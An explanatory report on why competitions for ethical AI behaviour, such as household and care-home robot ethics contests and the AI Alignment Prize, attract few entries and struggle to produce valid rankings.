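# Why competitions on normative AI behaviour struggle for entries and valid rankings

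## What is a competition on normative AI behaviour, and what would make its ranking valid?

A competition on normative AI behaviour invites teams to build AI systems that act well by a moral, social or legal standard. The organisers set a task, score every system by the same rules and usually publish a ranking. Suppose a teenage girl who is too young to drink tells her family's household robot to bring her a beer. If the organisers scored only task completion, the robot that brought the beer fastest would win. In a competition on normative behaviour, the score depends on whether the robot should have fetched the beer at all, and on what it does instead. It might refuse, check with her mother, or bring a glass of water and explain why.

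### The parts of a competition

The example is close to a real one. Roboethics to Design & Development's *Challenge Details* describes a simulated house built for a 2021 contest. A mother, a baby, a teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend and a dog live there, and the objects in the house include an alcoholic drink, an adult dose of a painkiller, bleach and a kitchen knife. Each request to the robot specifies who is asking, what they want, and to whom or where it should go. Teams write the code that accepts or rejects these requests. According to the contest's *Challenge Overview*, the organisers supplied ready-made navigation and grasping so that teams could concentrate on the ethics.

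The entrants are teams, and an entry is one system, policy or document that a team submits for scoring. Registrations and repeat attempts by the same team do not count as entries. A scenario is one test situation, here a particular arrangement of people and objects plus one request. For the scoring rule, the robot contest's organisers planned to have a panel of roboticists, ethicists, students and laypeople award points from a rubric, a written list of criteria.

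Aggregation then combines the points from many scenarios and several criteria into one number per entry, and the entries are ranked by that number. The method of aggregation can decide the winner by itself. Suppose robot A earns 9 out of 10 for keeping people safe and 4 for respecting what they want, while robot B earns 6 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 7 to 6.5. If safety counts double, A wins by 7.3 to 6.7, even though the scores on each criterion are the same. Real contests also have to choose weights. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), on a contest between AI agents for industrial tasks, reports that the team in eleventh and last place scored 32.767 for planning, 43.680 for execution and 39.315 overall, which is consistent with weights of 40 and 60 per cent.

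Most of this is standard. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, take the usual design from the statistician David Donoho: public training data, enrolled competitors with a common task, and a referee that automatically scores each entry on data the competitors cannot see. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, include an objective evaluation function in their definition of an AI competition. Nobody has such a function for the beer, so people have to do the scoring, which Ustyuzhanin and Carlens regard as a considerable stretch of the usual design.

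### Behaviour, judgements and ideas

Contests that look alike can rank different things. A contest could ask an AI system whether it is right to bring a fifteen-year-old a beer, or it could request the beer and record whether the system complies or refuses. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan illustrate the difference in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* with a chatbot whose user wants pornographic material made from a photo of an ex-partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves the information that revenge porn is wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses to produce the material although it could. A system may not act on its judgements, so a high score for judgements is weak evidence about conduct. Dennis and colleagues observe that benchmarks for language models have mostly tested judgements.

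The robot contest scores behaviour, but not only behaviour. According to its *Deliverables & Evaluation* page, teams had to submit a report of two to four pages and a short video as well as their code, and the judges were to consider all three. A team that explains itself well may therefore score higher than a team whose robot behaves just as well. An example of a contest on judgements is the $100,000 prize that the ML Safety Newsletter announced in 2022. Entrants had to improve how well AI systems recognise moral ambiguity, on the reasoning that a system that notices it can proceed cautiously or call in a human.

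The same issue of the newsletter advertised contests of a different kind. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 in total for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on its assumptions about the future of AI. Judges in these contests rank test cases and arguments that people have thought up, so winning first prize doesn't show how any AI system behaves. These contests are relevant here as evidence of who enters, what reward they are offered, and how much work entering takes.

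### What the scores have to get right

Ground truth is the set of answers that the organisers treat as correct when they score entries. Sculley and colleagues describe an unusually clean case, the CAFA 5 challenge, in which 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out. Findings published months later supplied the answers. No later finding will settle the beer case, so the organisers must pick a standard, whether the law, the mother's wishes or the majority view of a panel, and people dispute whether any such standard can be called truth.

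While a contest is running, entrants can often see a public leaderboard and change their entries to try to climb it. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, may also keep a private leaderboard. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones, meaning that entrants had tuned their work to the visible data. However, Sculley and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Kaggle, cite research in which the public ranking predicted the private ranking remarkably well. Those contests generally had plenty of test data, so the finding is less reassuring when the visible part of a contest consists of a handful of scenarios.

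The remedy is a hidden test set, meaning scenarios the organisers keep from entrants and use for the final scores. In the robot contest, teams received a few example scenarios, and the organisers planned to test the robots on those and on unseen ones. A team that knows the daughter will ask for beer can add one line of code that refuses her whenever she asks for alcohol. That line would not apply if the boyfriend asked for the drink and wanted it left in the daughter's bedroom.

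Even a well-guarded test can lack construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it and a metric that scores the task. A fault in any link between them undermines the claim that the score measures the phenomenon. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Among those that defined their phenomenon, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, and alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", were often among them.

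The robot contest's sample code obeys the mother and answers everyone else with "No way I am doing this for you". This looks exemplary in the beer scenario, but the same rule would make the robot deny the daughter a cup of water, and carry bleach to the baby if the mother asked.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) found something similar by experiment. They gave six language models and members of the public twelve moral vignettes from earlier research, then had 590 assessors compare the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five questions, which ranged from spotting the morally relevant features to reaching a clear conclusion. On twelve new vignettes, which hid the relevant features among irrelevant detail, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at spotting those features. The models date from 2024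 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, but it still shows how a test can mislead. A contest on the older vignettes would have credited systems with spotting relevant features that the vignettes' writers had already picked out for them.

It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the buried features, because the older vignettes may also have been in the models' training data. The assessors also rated the answers of professional philosophers no higher than those of laypeople. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday dilemmas, or the assessors may have partly rewarded style, a possibility that Kilov and colleagues list among their limitations.

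Reliability is a more modest requirement, that measuring the same entry again should give the same result. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four language models 2,939 dilemmas, three times each, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Depending on the model, the verdicts differed between runs on roughly 4 to 13 per cent of the dilemmas. In a contest with twenty such scenarios, about one to three verdicts per entry could change on a re-run, so a lead of one scenario would mean very little. Human judges vary too. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, an average of about 73 per cent of assessors sided with the majority on a given comparison. That is better than chance, but by less than it seems, because groups of eight to twelve people choosing at random would average a little over 60 per cent.

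Ranking stability is the degree to which the order of entries stays the same under reasonable changes in scenarios, judges or scoring rules. *Competitions in AI* (2023) tests it by resampling, and applies the method to three international competitions without running any entry again. In the common form of resampling, an analyst of a competition with twenty scenarios draws twenty of them at random, allowing repeats, works out the ranking on that draw, and repeats the process a thousand times. If robot A comes first in 550 draws and robot B in 450, the first prize depended largely on which scenarios the organisers happened to write.

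A ranking can be stable even when the scores are unreliable, provided the gaps between entries are wide. A stable ranking can still be worthless if it measures the wrong thing. For example, ranking the robots by how fast they reach the fridge would produce the same order under almost any resampling, but speed doesn't measure how well they follow norms.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers use a rank correlation, a number between 1 and −1, to measure how far a ranking has shifted. A value of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, 0 means that they show no relation, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's version is the easiest to work out by hand. It subtracts the number of pairs of entries that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides the result by the total number of pairs.

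Four robots make six pairs. Say the public leaderboard reads A, B, C, D, and the hidden test set then gives one of these orders:

| Order on the hidden test set | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, B, D, C | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 6 | −1 |

Two rows have the same coefficient, 0.67, but in one the prize goes to a different team, while in the other only the bottom two places change. The coefficient alone doesn't show whether the winner changed, so anyone who cares about that also has to check the top of the ranking.

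The number of entries matters too. Four robots can finish in 24 orders, and 4 of those orders have a correlation of 0.67 or higher with any given ranking. Two unrelated rankings would therefore correlate this strongly one time in six. With ten entries, a correlation this high would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

### Too few entries, and rankings that do not show who did best

Competitions on normative behaviour face two problems. The first is that they attract very few entries. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022) reports that the robot contest drew one submission in 2021 and five in 2022. A typical contest at the time had about ten entries on the small platform EvalAI and about 1,200 on Kaggle. The second is that the ranking may not show who did best, either because the scores measure something else or because the order would change with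 a different set of scenarios.

A contest can attract few entries and still rank them validly. If three teams' robots face two hundred unseen scenarios and the judges largely agree, the ranking of the three may be sound. But the organisers cannot learn how good an ethical robot could be, because a team that would have beaten all three may not have entered. With only one entry there is nothing to rank, although the judges can still score it accurately or inaccurately against the rubric.

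A competition can also draw many entries without producing a valid ranking, a familiar problem in ordinary machine learning. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest on radio signals from space in which the organisers had processed the files class by class and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could easily read the answers from the file metadata. More entries would not have made the scores a better measure of signal detection. Likewise, if every scenario in the household calls for a refusal, a robot that refuses everything at least ties for first place, however many teams enter.

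Having more entrants can help make a ranking valid. Sculley and colleagues argue that when thousands of teams work on the same data, somebody soon finds a leak and reports it. A contest with five entries has few people looking. But steps that attract more entries can also change what the ranking measures. The first part of the 2022 robot contest asked for a written ethics proposal, which is far less work than a functioning robot. Ranking the proposals compares written policies, and a robot might still fail to follow them.

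## How many entries have such competitions drawn?

The household-robot contest drew one entry in 2021 and five in 2022. Its 2023 successor, set in a care home, drew at least two teams. Other contests on ethics or cooperation have attracted about twenty, about forty and more than a hundred teams, so the subject doesn't put everyone off. However, they asked for different kinds of work, and some counted sign-ups while others counted finished entries.

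### One finished robot in 2021

The first contest was part of RO-MAN 2021, a conference on human-robot interaction. Entrants programmed a simulated TIAGo++, a commercial service robot, to carry objects around the house. According to *Challenge Overview*, a team needed only one member who knew some Python, and nobody needed experience with robots. Teams did have to install Docker, which gave them all the same software environment. First prize was 1,000 Canadian dollars, and the Open Roboethics Institute, a think tank on the ethics of robots, offered a further 500 dollars for a "citizen's award".

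In *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022), the organisers describe the task as one that "anyone with basic programming skills can tackle". Only seven teams attempted it and one handed in a full submission, according to *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021), a post on the robotics news site Robohub. A drop like this, from the teams that start to the teams whose work the judges can score, is a participation funnel.

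It is unclear why the other six teams stopped, but they may have had too little time. Robohub's *RO-MAN 2021 Roboethics Competition* (2021) appeared on 23 July, sixteen days before the judging on 8 August. A team that first heard of the contest there had about two weeks to set up the simulator, write the code and prepare a report and a video. Some teams, however, may have seen earlier notices.

The one complete entry came from four graduate students at the University of Toronto, who called it "Jeeves, the Ethically Designed Interface", or JEDI. They started from three principles. The robot should prevent harm to its users, itself and its surroundings. It should respect people's privacy. And it should act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. From these the team derived five rules:

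1. Only the owner of an item may request it, and the owner may have it delivered to anyone in the house.
2. The robot refuses a delivery that would create a hazard.
3. The robot delivers no alcohol while the mother is out.
4. Whoever receives an object must know how to use it without damaging it.
5. The robot refuses if someone for whom the object is dangerous is near the person asking.

Some requests are easy to decide under these rules. If the daughter wants chocolate taken to the baby while the dog is in the room, the robot refuses, because chocolate is dangerous for dogs. It also refuses the boyfriend's request for alcohol, since only the mother may request it. The mother's work documents are a harder case. She is a police officer, and the first rule would let her have confidential papers delivered to anyone in the house, but in the team's own example the robot gives them only to her.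 The privacy principle apparently overrides the rule here, but the published summary doesn't explain when a principle takes precedence over a rule.

The judges' rubric had four ten-point scales, one of which was built on five ethical scales. If the four counted equally, the five ethical scales together accounted for only a quarter of the points. Robohub reports eleven judges, but another account reports eight. Perhaps eleven people agreed to judge and eight took part, but that is a guess.

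According to Robohub's recap, *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), the judges generally liked the entry and found it understandable and simple to implement. Their main worry was that it would not carry over to other situations, which they illustrated with hypothetical cases. In one, the mother had bought the robot together with a long-term girlfriend. Timothy Lee, an expert in mechatronics, asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made the wrong decision. Tae Wan Kim, a professor of business ethics, imagined an armed thief breaking in. The robot would give the mother's gun only to the mother, even if the daughter needed it to defend herself.

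In another of these cases, the mother buys her daughter a piece of jewellery small enough to be dangerous to the baby and the dog. The first rule lets the daughter ask for it because she owns it, but the fifth rule makes the robot refuse while the baby or the dog is near her. The robot does reach an answer, but the daughter could reasonably object that she cannot get her own birthday present in her own living room. The gun case shows a different weakness, which is that the rules sort objects into harmless, hazardous and personal ones and do not reclassify them when a burglar comes in. A member of the team conceded a milder version of this problem, that some objects will stop being hazardous as the baby grows up.

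The Open Roboethics Institute also polled 172 people, mostly from the United States, about the design. About 43 per cent found the solution effective, around 40 per cent were undecided and about 18 per cent viewed it negatively. But about 60 per cent disliked one of the design's three principles, the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. Respondents also seemed to value privacy above physical safety, whereas the team had put preventing harm first. Robohub suggests that people may not have believed that a home robot could hurt anyone.

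The 43 per cent could be high or low for a household robot, because the respondents had no second design to compare with the first. They were also all North American, as Robohub points out, and were giving opinions on a proposed solution, so their answers are weak evidence about how the robot would behave in a real house.

### Written proposals in 2022 and 2023

The organisers split the second contest, held at the robotics conference ICRA in 2022, into two parts. The first part required only a written ethics proposal and drew five entries, from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second part was a hackathon, a short programming event, in which teams could implement any of the proposals and new participants could join.

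The Open Roboethics Institute published a one-sentence description of each proposal. EthioFetch checks that a delivery is safe and that the object is allowed for both the person asking and the destination. The Ethical Home Robot checks the access rules and the requester's state of mind, follows safety procedures during the task, and listens for feedback afterwards. R2D2 calculates a risk rating for the situation. A fourth team proposed a behaviour tree, a branching series of checks on who is asking, what they have asked for before and how they seem to feel. The fifth, the Value Trained Fetch-Bot, would use reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to fetch items from the permitted areas of the house.

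These robots could respond differently to the teenager's request for a beer. EthioFetch would refuse her if someone had recorded that she has no permission to drink. R2D2's response would depend on how much risk the team was willing to accept. The sentence describing the Fetch-Bot covers places but not people, so on that sentence alone the robot might bring her a beer from any room it is allowed to enter. The full proposals presumably went further, but a judge comparing them still has to work out what each robot would do, and two judges may fill the same gap differently.

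The easier format may have helped raise entries from one to five, but the two contests differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of dropping the code. The second contest came a year later, so more people could have heard of it. The host conference was also very large, with 7,876 registered participants according to Robohub's *#ICRA2022 Competitions* (2022). However, the contest was one of ten major competitions held there that week, and the others may have drawn entrants away.

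The two figures also measure different things, working robots in 2021 and documents in 2022. The single robot of 2021 should be compared with the number of teams that finished one at the hackathon, but neither the institute's announcement nor Robohub's article gives that number.

A third contest took place at ICRA 2023 in London. BRAC University (2023), in Bangladesh, announced that four of its students had won a People's Choice Award there for guidelines inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The scenario moved from the family home to a care home for the elderly. Entrants wrote a report on how the robot should behave and made a video to persuade a technical audience that the behaviour was feasible. They did not have to program anything, although the aim was again for somebody to implement the ideas at the conference.

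Another entry, *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), is public in full. It borrows an idea from the training of guide dogs, which learn to disobey commands that would put their handlers in danger. The proposed robot would go through five steps. It would start with fixed goals, such as the residents' health. It would then work out what the person wants at the moment, and after that how the person expects to get it. Next, it would check whether that plan conflicts with the fixed goals. If so, it would try to resolve the conflict by offering an alternative, refusing with an explanation, or ignoring the instruction.

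Their example is a resident called Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers chewing gum that is already within reach. Mohammed insists on the bag, so the robot concludes that he wants the cigarettes that may be in it. It declines to fetch the bag and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. If a visitor made the same request, the robot would simply say that nobody may smoke there.

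Paster and colleagues list the weaknesses themselves. The bag might contain a phone. Mohammed might care more about smoking than about his health, in which case the robot would be overruling him rather than helping him towards a goal he shares. The most serious weakness for a contest on ethics is that designers must decide when a robot should disobey. A judge can give the entry high marks for its reasoning and still not know how the robot would handle a request that the paper doesn't discuss. The entry proposes several tests, the simplest being a simulation in which the robot only reports whether it would fetch the bag or disobey. It contains no results, which the rules allowed because the contest didn't ask for code.

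The report's co-authors included Peter Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and executive director of Sony AI America, and a scientist from the US Naval Research Laboratory. At least one established group therefore thought the contest worth a detailed report. The total number of entries is unclear. There were at least the two described here, and there may have been several times more.

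### Contests that asked for other kinds of work

EthicsNet held an earlier contest, in 2018, that required even less technical setup. It offered up to $10,000 for ideas on how to design a public collection of examples of considerate behaviour from which AI systems could learn. The contest ran for eight weeks and was open to anyone. *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, the contest page by the founder, Watson, lists 176 teams. But in an update on 22 August, three days before the deadline, Watson wrote that almost 20 teams had submitted something.

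Some of the remaining teams probably entered in the last three days, so the final number may have been higher, but most of the 176 seem only to have signed up. Five entrants shared the prize money. If the final total was close to 20, about one in four won something, which is far better odds than in most contests.

The EthicsNet judges ranked plans for a dataset, not the behaviour of a system trained on it. They awarded 30 of 100 points for viability, 20 each for innovativeness, quality and practical implementation, and 10 for considering the needs of different cultures and stakeholders.

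A more recent contest pays for moral dilemmas. In Microsoft Research Asia's *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026), open from May to August 2026, participants wrote realistic dilemmas, each with a proposed answer and a justification. Reviewers first tried each dilemma on AI models and kept only those the models could not answer correctly. Experts in fields such as psychology, philosophy and computer science then judged those that remained. The contest's website, Microsoft Research Asia's *Global AI Values Challenge*, offers 200 or 500 yuan (very roughly 30 or 70 US dollars) for each accepted dilemma.

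In this scheme, a participant who writes one good dilemma gets paid even if someone else writes ten better ones. Microsoft Research Asia does not appear to have published how many dilemmas it received or accepted. Either number would be hard to compare with a count of teams, because one person can submit many dilemmas. The number accepted would also depend on the screening models, since a stronger model would probably answer more of the dilemmas and leave fewer to pay for.

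Contests on moral judgement can attract dozens of teams when entrants only have to submit predictions. In 2023, SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks on language processing, included a task on identifying the human values behind an argument. An argument for banning smoking in bars, for instance, might appeal to health or security. Thirty-nine teams submitted results, but the task tested systems' judgements rather than their behaviour.

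The 2026 *Shared Task on Pluralistic Value Alignment Across China, Indonesia, and Sri Lanka* combines similar tasks from the three countries and requires one system that answers questions for all of them. Strong results on one country cannot make up for weak results on another. *Registration and Leaderboard*, its page for entrants, lists 4,000 Chinese, 1,834 Indonesian and 1,000 Sri Lankan test items, of which the organisers hold back 80 per cent for the final scores. Teams may have up to four members. The page did not yet show a leaderboard or give the number of teams.

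Competitions open to creative work have drawn more people. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) collects opinions on AI from people in more than 70 countries. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* invited the public to make something with the data and had more than 500 participants from 30 countries, who produced poems, films, games and stories as well as research papers and benchmarks. Only some of that work concerns how to test AI behaviour, and the 500 figure is for participants, not finished works.

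Contests that require a working agent are at the other extreme. The 2023 Melting Pot contest, on cooperation between AI agents in simulated games, drew more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. MineRL BASALT (open-ended tasks in the game Minecraft) and Concordia (cooperation between agents built on language models) also had several working agents to rank. In the *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* (2022), which covered safety but not moral dilemmas, 36 teams registered and nine took part in the final phase.

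| Contest | What entrants had to submit | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot, 2021 | Code for a simulated robot, a report and a video | 7, then 1 | Teams that tried, then full entries |
| Household robot, 2022 | A written ethics proposal | 5 | Proposals; no figure for robots built at the hackathon |
| Care-home robot, 2023 | A report and a video | At least 2 | Entries known from their authors or university |
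| EthicsNet, 2018 | A design for a dataset | 176, then almost 20 | Teams listed, then teams that had submitted three days before the deadline |
| Global AI Value Challenge, 2026 | Dilemmas with answers | No figure | – |
| SemEval task on human values, 2023 | Predicted values for each argument | 39 | Teams that submitted results |
| Pluralistic value alignment, 2026 | One set of predictions for three countries | No figure | – |
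| Global Dialogues Challenge | Research or creative work | Over 500 | Participants |
| Melting Pot, 2023 | Working agents for simulated games | Over 600, in over 100 teams | Participants and teams |
| Safe Robot Learning, 2022 | A working robot-learning system | 36, then 9 | Registered teams, then teams in the final phase |

### How far the counts can be compared

The size of a competition depends heavily on what is counted. EthicsNet listed about nine times as many teams as had submitted. Counting people instead of entries also inflates the figure. The single entry of 2021 had four authors, and the two known entries of 2023 had nine between them, so an organiser who reported "participants" could make either contest sound reasonably busy. CIP's 500 participants and SemEval's 39 teams are also different units, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that CIP's contest was thirteen times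 the size of SemEval's.

Completion rates are somewhat easier to compare, since each is calculated from two counts in the same contest. About 14 per cent of the seven teams that tried the 2021 robot task finished it. At EthicsNet, roughly 11 per cent of the listed teams had submitted shortly before the deadline, and in the contest on safe robot learning, 25 per cent of the registered teams reached the final phase. EthicsNet had therefore lost about as large a share of its teams as the 2021 robot task, although it asked only for a written idea. But anyone could join EthicsNet by clicking a button, and losing a team that did nothing more matters less than losing one that gave up halfway through the programming.

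Not all of these competitions lacked entries. The SemEval task and Melting Pot both had enough teams for a meaningful ranking, judging by numbers alone. Even the five proposals of 2022 were about half the usual field on the small platform EvalAI. Small academic contests tend to draw few entrants whatever their subject.

The counts fit a narrower claim, that the shortage is worst where entrants must build a working ethical agent. The evidence is thin, because of the contests here, only the 2021 one both asked for that and published a count. Melting Pot entrants also had to build agents, and it did not struggle for entries, so building an agent cannot be the whole obstacle. One difference is that Melting Pot's games produce the score, so entrants can see whether a change has helped. The robot teams in the 2021 contest had to decide what was right, program it, and defend it to a panel whose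 members might disagree with them and with each other. That contest was also new and its prize was small, and either could explain the turnout.

Organisers of the newer contests have mostly asked for something other than a working agent. Microsoft Research Asia asked for dilemmas, and entrants to the shared task on three countries submit predictions. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, with a first prize of $20,000, is for research on how AI systems treat one another, including experiments, benchmarks and principles of conduct. It is open until 1 May 2027, so the final number of entries is not yet known. These contests may well draw more entries than the household robot contest did, but we would learn little from a large turnout about how many teams are willing to build an agent that behaves ethically.

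The published record probably also makes turnout look better than it was. A contest that receives no entries has no winner to announce, and its organisers have little reason to write a paper about it. The organisers of the 2021 robot contest were unusual in publishing their embarrassing number and then writing up the lessons. The surviving evidence for 2023 comes from people who entered, one of them through a university that was celebrating a prize. Contests with two or three discouraged entrants and no award ceremony probably left much less evidence. The missing results from 2026 don't suggest low turnout, because organisers often take months to publish.

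## What makes people enter a competition and finish it?

People are likely to enter a competition if they expect to gain more from it than the work will cost them. In a simple version of this decision, a team enters if

p × V + L + R + P > C

where p is the team's chance of winning and V is the prize. L, R and P are the values it puts on learning, reputation and publication, and C is the cost of the work. Few teams would calculate like this, and any price for reputation is artificial, but the formula shows how much the other rewards have to contribute when the prize is small.

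The household-robot contest of 2021 offered a first prize of 1,000 Canadian dollars. A team that expected three equally good rivals and 80 hours of work, valued at 20 dollars an hour, would have expected winnings of 250 dollars and costs of 1,600. Learning, reputation and publication would therefore have to be worth more than 1,350 dollars to the team. Even a team certain to win both the first prize and the 500-dollar citizen's award would be 100 dollars short of covering its costs.

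The chance of winning also depends on who else enters. If a contest has few entrants, each has better odds, which should attract more teams until entering is no longer worthwhile for another team. A contest may still stay nearly empty because people haven't heard of it, don't know how good the odds are, or wouldn't find the rewards worth the work even if they were certain to win.

### What entrants report

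A technical contest can realistically take an entrant 80 hours. That is the median in *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a survey covering 80 competitions held with two conferences in 2021. Entrants to such contests write software that, for example, outlines an organ in a medical scan. Asked why they took part, 70 per cent of the 249 respondents chose knowledge exchange and 65 per cent the chance to compare their method with others. About half wanted access to the data or a share in a publication, and 42 per cent wanted to win. Only 16 per cent said that prize money was important, but some of the contests offered none, so the figure probably understates how much prize money attracts entrants when it is offered.

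The typical respondent decided to submit only two and a half weeks before the deadline, after about 60 hours of work. Teams therefore decide first whether to start and later whether to finish. By then they cannot get those 60 hours back, so they only have to compare the remaining work with what they would gain by submitting. They keep what they have learned even if they don't submit, but the prize, the ranking and most of the publicity go only to teams that do. If that is right, a contest whose main attraction is learning could get many sign-ups but few entries.

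A team also learns from the early work how good its chances are. Before deciding to submit, 46 per cent of respondents had spent much of their time running a baseline, a standard method to compare with their own. A team that cannot beat the baseline has good reason to stop. In the household-robot contest, a team could check whether its robot delivered the chocolate, but not whether a panel would approve of the delivery.

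Eisenmann and colleagues surveyed only people who had submitted an entry. Almost a third said they did not have enough time, and most of these wanted extra weeks, not days or months. A quarter said their computing equipment held them back. Both problems were probably more common among everyone who started, because the survey left out anyone who ran out of time completely or had no suitable computer.

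More than half of the respondents had never entered a machine-learning competition before. Their odds of winning were probably worse than the number of rivals suggested. *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) linked the survey to the final rankings and found that the typical entrant was a doctoral student, while the typical leader of a winning team had a doctorate and five years' experience in biomedical imaging.

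### Prize money and rivals

Economists have long studied contests, mostly to find out how hard people work after entering. The best evidence on the effect of the number of rivals comes from TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. TopCoder divided several hundred contestants at a time into virtual rooms of up to 20. Everyone had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, but competed mainly against the others in their room.

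*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) compares 9,661 cases in which a room of competitors tackled a problem. The number of people in each room varied mostly by chance, which made the comparison possible. After adjustment for skill, each additional rival lowered the average score by almost 5 points, from a mean of 283. Going from 15 to 20 people would therefore lower the average score by about 8 per cent, probably because people try less hard when they have less chance of winning.

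With more rivals, the best score in the room hardly fell, because somebody was more likely to find an unusually good solution. The effect depended on the problem. Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5 points on problems from a single field, such as simple mathematics, but raised it by about 2 points on problems that combined several fields.

Designing an ethical robot combines programming with ethics, so extra entrants might improve the best entry there too, though this extrapolates from 75-minute problems with automatic scoring. The study also can't show what attracts people to competitions, since everyone in it had already signed up.

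Cash may matter less than reputation. Only about a third of TopCoder's contests paid any, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. Contestants earned a public rating, and firms such as Google and Facebook encouraged some job applicants to get one. A new contest on ethics has no rating that employers would recognise, so it would need another source of reputation, such as a well-known host or a publication.

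Some people registered but did not turn up. Registration opened only three hours before the start, and they knew neither the problems nor their rivals, so neither could have deterred them. Rooms were emptier on weekdays, which suggests that people were busy. Some of the losses between registration and entry in other contests probably have similarly ordinary causes.

There is some direct evidence that money attracts entrants. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) cites a field experiment on Google Answers, a service where people offered payment for answers to their questions. Larger prizes increased participation but did not improve the quality of the answers. A larger prize might therefore bring a competition more entries without improving its best system.

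How to divide the money is less clear. *Crowdsearch* (2023) describes two theoretical analyses of the same model, in which people choose whether to enter but not how hard to work. With the total prize money fixed, Ghosh and Kleinberg found that a set number of equal prizes attracts the most participants, while Sarne and Lepioshkin found that a single prize does.

If all entrants are equally good, splitting the prize money does not change their average winnings. With $10,000 and 20 such entrants, each can expect $500, whether there is one prize of $10,000 or ten of $1,000. But when abilities differ, a beginner who might come eighth but will never come first has nothing to gain from a single prize, while the favourite prefers it. Several smaller prizes therefore seem better for a contest that hopes to attract newcomers, though neither the theory nor the TopCoder data is conclusive.

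### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize, funded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, rewarded ideas for making AI systems do what people intend. Like the robot contest's written proposals, the entries were arguments rather than working systems, and a blog post could win. The organisers ran the prize four times in about a year, and participation fell while the payout per entry rose.

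| Round | Open for entries | Count | Planned or minimum total | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | Over 40 entries | $5,000 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 entries | $10,000 | $15,000 | About $405 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 participants | $10,000 | $10,000 | About $833 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 entries | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

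The last column is the average value of p × V. It rose more than fivefold, so if cash alone decided who entered, the later rounds should have drawn the most entries. But potential entrants couldn't know these figures when deciding, because the number of entries and the final payout became known only afterwards. In the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the planned total after seeing the entries. The organisers paid more than the announced amount in every round except the third.

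Dividing the announced prize total by the number of entries in the previous round gives a better estimate of what people could expect to win: $250 for the second round, about $270 for the third and about $833 for the fourth. Expected winnings were therefore roughly level when participation collapsed and had tripled by the time it fell again, so falling prizes cannot explain the decline. Anyone who remembered the earlier bonuses had reason to expect even more.

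However, the decline may be less steep than it looks. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants rather than entries in the third round, and allowed only one entry per person from the fourth round onward. If the second round's 37 entries came from 25 people, participation then fell by about half, not two thirds.

Entries may have fallen sharply after two busy rounds because people had already finished and submitted their old drafts. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round, wrote that the winning essay had been about 20 per cent finished for months and would probably have stayed that way without the prize. A new prize can prompt people to finish many such drafts, but only once. This would fit the pattern of entries, though nobody seems to have counted how many began as old drafts. Fading novelty on its own fits poorly, because the second round drew almost as many entries as the first.

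The summary on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the prize, lists two bottlenecks, low prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. Prestige mattered to some entrants. Tom Everitt, a winner of the second round, wrote that the recognition was more important than the money. Low prestige could explain why there were few entries, but it could explain the decline only if prestige also fell, perhaps because each smaller round made the prize look less important.

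The organisers' lack of time is a good reason for closing the prize, but it doesn't explain the decline in participation well. It could have reduced participation if entrants had received less feedback, but with fewer entries the organisers should have had more time for each. Entrants' lack of time does not explain much either. After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev suspected that two and a half months had been too short and kept the fourth round open for five and a half. The fourth round drew about 0.4 entries a week, compared with about 1.1 participants a week in the third.

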